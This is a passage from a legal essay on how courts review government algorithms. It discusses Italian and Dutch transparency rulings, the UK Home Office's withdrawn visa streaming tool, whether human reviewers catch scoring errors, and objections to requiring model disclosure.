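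*Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) highlights a passage in which the judges recognised that an algorithm takes technical, computing and statistical skills as well as legal ones. They did not accept this as an excuse, and the ministry had to translate the technical formula into the legal rule it was supposed to carry out, so that citizens and judges could follow it.

Decision 8472 of December 2019, on teacher transfers, kept the requirement of knowability and added that a human must be able to check the automated decision and confirm or reject it, and that the algorithm must not discriminate. The court also held that a supplier cannot rely on confidentiality, because it accepts the transparency that public decisions require when it provides a tool for making them.

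These standards work best for systems of written rules. Raad van State warns that the Dutch cases all concerned rule-based algorithms. People can check such rules against the law, as with Spain's BOSCO program, but they cannot check the points in a risk score this way. For a model learned from data, the duty to disclose assumptions is probably the most useful part of the AERIUS standard, because those assumptions would include which past cases the agency treated as typical and what it counted as an overpayment.

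### A model withdrawn before judgment

An authority can also avoid scrutiny by giving up the model. Between 2015 and 2020, the UK Home Office used a "visa streaming" tool that sorted applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality. Officials examined high-risk applications more closely. Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, recounts that the public did not know about the practice until 2020, when the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and the legal group Foxglove challenged it as discriminatory by design.

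The Home Office replied that it used the tool only to allocate applications, not to decide them, and that it complied with equality law. In August 2020, before any hearing, it promised to stop using the tool and review it. Palmiotto notes that the full details of the algorithm are still unknown.

The claimants got what they wanted for future applicants sooner than a judgment could have given it. But people the Home Office had refused since 2015 did not learn whether their stream had affected the outcome. No court ruled on the argument that sorting applications is harmless if an official makes the final decision, so other authorities can still make that argument. CNAF makes a similar one about its score.

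Claimants can reduce this loss by insisting that any settlement require the authority to publish the model and its test results. An English court can also hear a claim that has become academic if it has a good public reason to, though it rarely does. At the least, a judge could ask the authority to preserve the withdrawn version, because people may later bring individual claims about it.

### When safeguards can replace insight

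The SyRI judgment left open the possibility that safeguards could compensate for a secret model. To decide whether a safeguard does so, a court should identify what it would have learned from disclosure and ask whether the safeguard provides the same assurance.

Independent prior review can almost make up for the missing evidence if the reviewers see the model, test it on real files and can refuse permission, but not if they only read the agency's own description. The court could also ask how often the reviewers have rejected or changed a model. If they had approved all 40 models they had seen, the agencies might have prepared well, but the judge would want to read a few of the reviews.

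A random comparison group is better than disclosure for showing that the model finds overpayments, and it reveals no secret indicators. It can't show that the agency needed disability data, and it doesn't help a mother whose declaration date is wrong. Human reconsideration is more useful to her if the reviewer has the original form and the power to cancel the check.

Expiry dates compensate for uncertainty about the future. The Raad van State recommends regular evaluation and, where possible, an expiry date in laws of this kind, partly to prevent authorities from collecting data for much longer than necessary. But a legislature can renew a law without reviewing any evidence, so the law should list the results that the agency must publish before renewal.

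### Whether reviewers correct the model

Authorities offer human review more readily than any other safeguard. Jak and Bastiaans (2018) explain in *De betekenis van de AVG voor geautomatiseerde besluitvorming door de overheid* that a decision remains subject to the GDPR's restrictions on automated decisions if an official routinely adopts the computer's result. The reviewer must have real influence and the authority to decide differently. Popescu Ljungholm (2026) worries in *Ensuring Justice and Non-Discrimination in Automated Decision-Making* that in practice even a perfunctory review can exempt a decision from these restrictions.

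The evidence on how well reviewers do is mixed. Staff rejected most of the EU's passenger-data matches, while Michigan's investigators let many false fraud findings stand. Neither result measures how often reviewers noticed a particular computer error.

A child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides a more direct test. A software fault caused its risk-scoring tool to show staff some miscalculated scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This is encouraging, but the staff also had information about the call and the family. A reviewer who sees only a score and a list of reasons is much less likely to notice a mistake.

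An agency cannot prove that its review works merely by reporting how often caseworkers disagree with the model. Caseworkers could reject 1,000 of the 5,000 selected households before any check. If they reject files at random, they will drop 180 of the 900 overpaid households, and precision among the remaining 4,000 will still be 18%. If they reject 970 correctly paid households and only 30 overpaid ones, precision will rise to about 22%. The rejection rate is 20% in both cases, but the agency could distinguish them by checking 100 of the rejected households. It would expect to find about 18 overpayments in the first case and three in the second.

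Another weakness of reconsidering decisions only after a complaint is that most people never complain. Jak and Bastiaans report that the Dutch Council of State's advisers favour human reconsideration when someone objects to an automated decision, but think that careful decision-making must not depend on an objection. The Michigan case supports the second point, since appeals had resolved only a small share of the fraud findings before the agency reviewed the rest and withdrew most of them.

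### Objections to demanding transparency

Human officials are opaque too. A caseworker who picks a family on a hunch may give a plausible reason afterwards, and nobody can inspect the caseworker's brain to check it. This is a good reason not to require perfect explanations from models, but courts should still examine them, because a court can run a model on the same file with one fact changed. That test does not work on a caseworker who remembers the first file. The law does not simply tolerate human opacity either, as shown by *Danfoss*, which concerned a pay system run by people.

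Judges may also misunderstand technical evidence. Raad van State admits that administrative judges know little about data and algorithms, and that the Netherlands has few registered experts in the field. It suggests a shared pool of experts for all courts, specialist deputy judges, and submissions from outside organisations. Dutch courts appoint experts in a small proportion of administrative cases, but when they do, the expert's view often decides the outcome. However, many of the facts needed to assess proportionality are counts of people, and a judge who can follow a dispute about road noise should be able to follow those.

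Strict demands could push agencies towards crude rules. Jak and Bastiaans cite a Dutch minister's warning that a duty to explain could limit the social value of complex algorithms. In the running example, the one-line income rule finds 520 overpayments and the model finds 900, a difference worth €570,000 a year at €1,500 each. A court can avoid much of this harm by requiring the same outcome evidence for both, because counting the overpayments found by a neural network is no harder than counting those found by a simple rule. Michigan's averaging rule was crude, and a requirement to test it would have quickly exposed its faults. The duty to explain individual decisions is harder for complex models to meet, and some useful ones may fail because of it. That seems acceptable to me where the agency can stop a family's income, but less so where it only sends a letter.

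Some critics think judges should defer to the legislature because it answers to voters. This is persuasive when parliament has seen and accepted the expected error rates, but often it hasn't seen them. Jak and Bastiaans want a specific law for each automated scheme where possible, because passing one makes the legislature consider whether the algorithm is necessary and proportionate. De Poorter and Goossens, in *Effectieve rechtsbescherming bij algoritmische besluitvorming in het bestuursrecht*, add that legislatures increasingly leave wide discretion to the administration, while officials have less control over what their algorithms do. They conclude that courts need to review the substance of such decisions.

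Disclosure can make a bad scheme look respectable, and I find this objection the hardest to answer. An agency that loses because its model is secret may publish the weights, add an explanatory leaflet and carry on checking the same families. A court that already has evidence that the burden is excessive should therefore say so, rather than rest its judgment on secrecy alone. The Dutch nitrogen programme failed for a reason that better factsheets could not have fixed. In May 2019, two years after asking for the missing data, the Council of State ruled that the authorities could not base permits on the programme, because it allowed new emissions in return for improvements to nature that were not yet certain.
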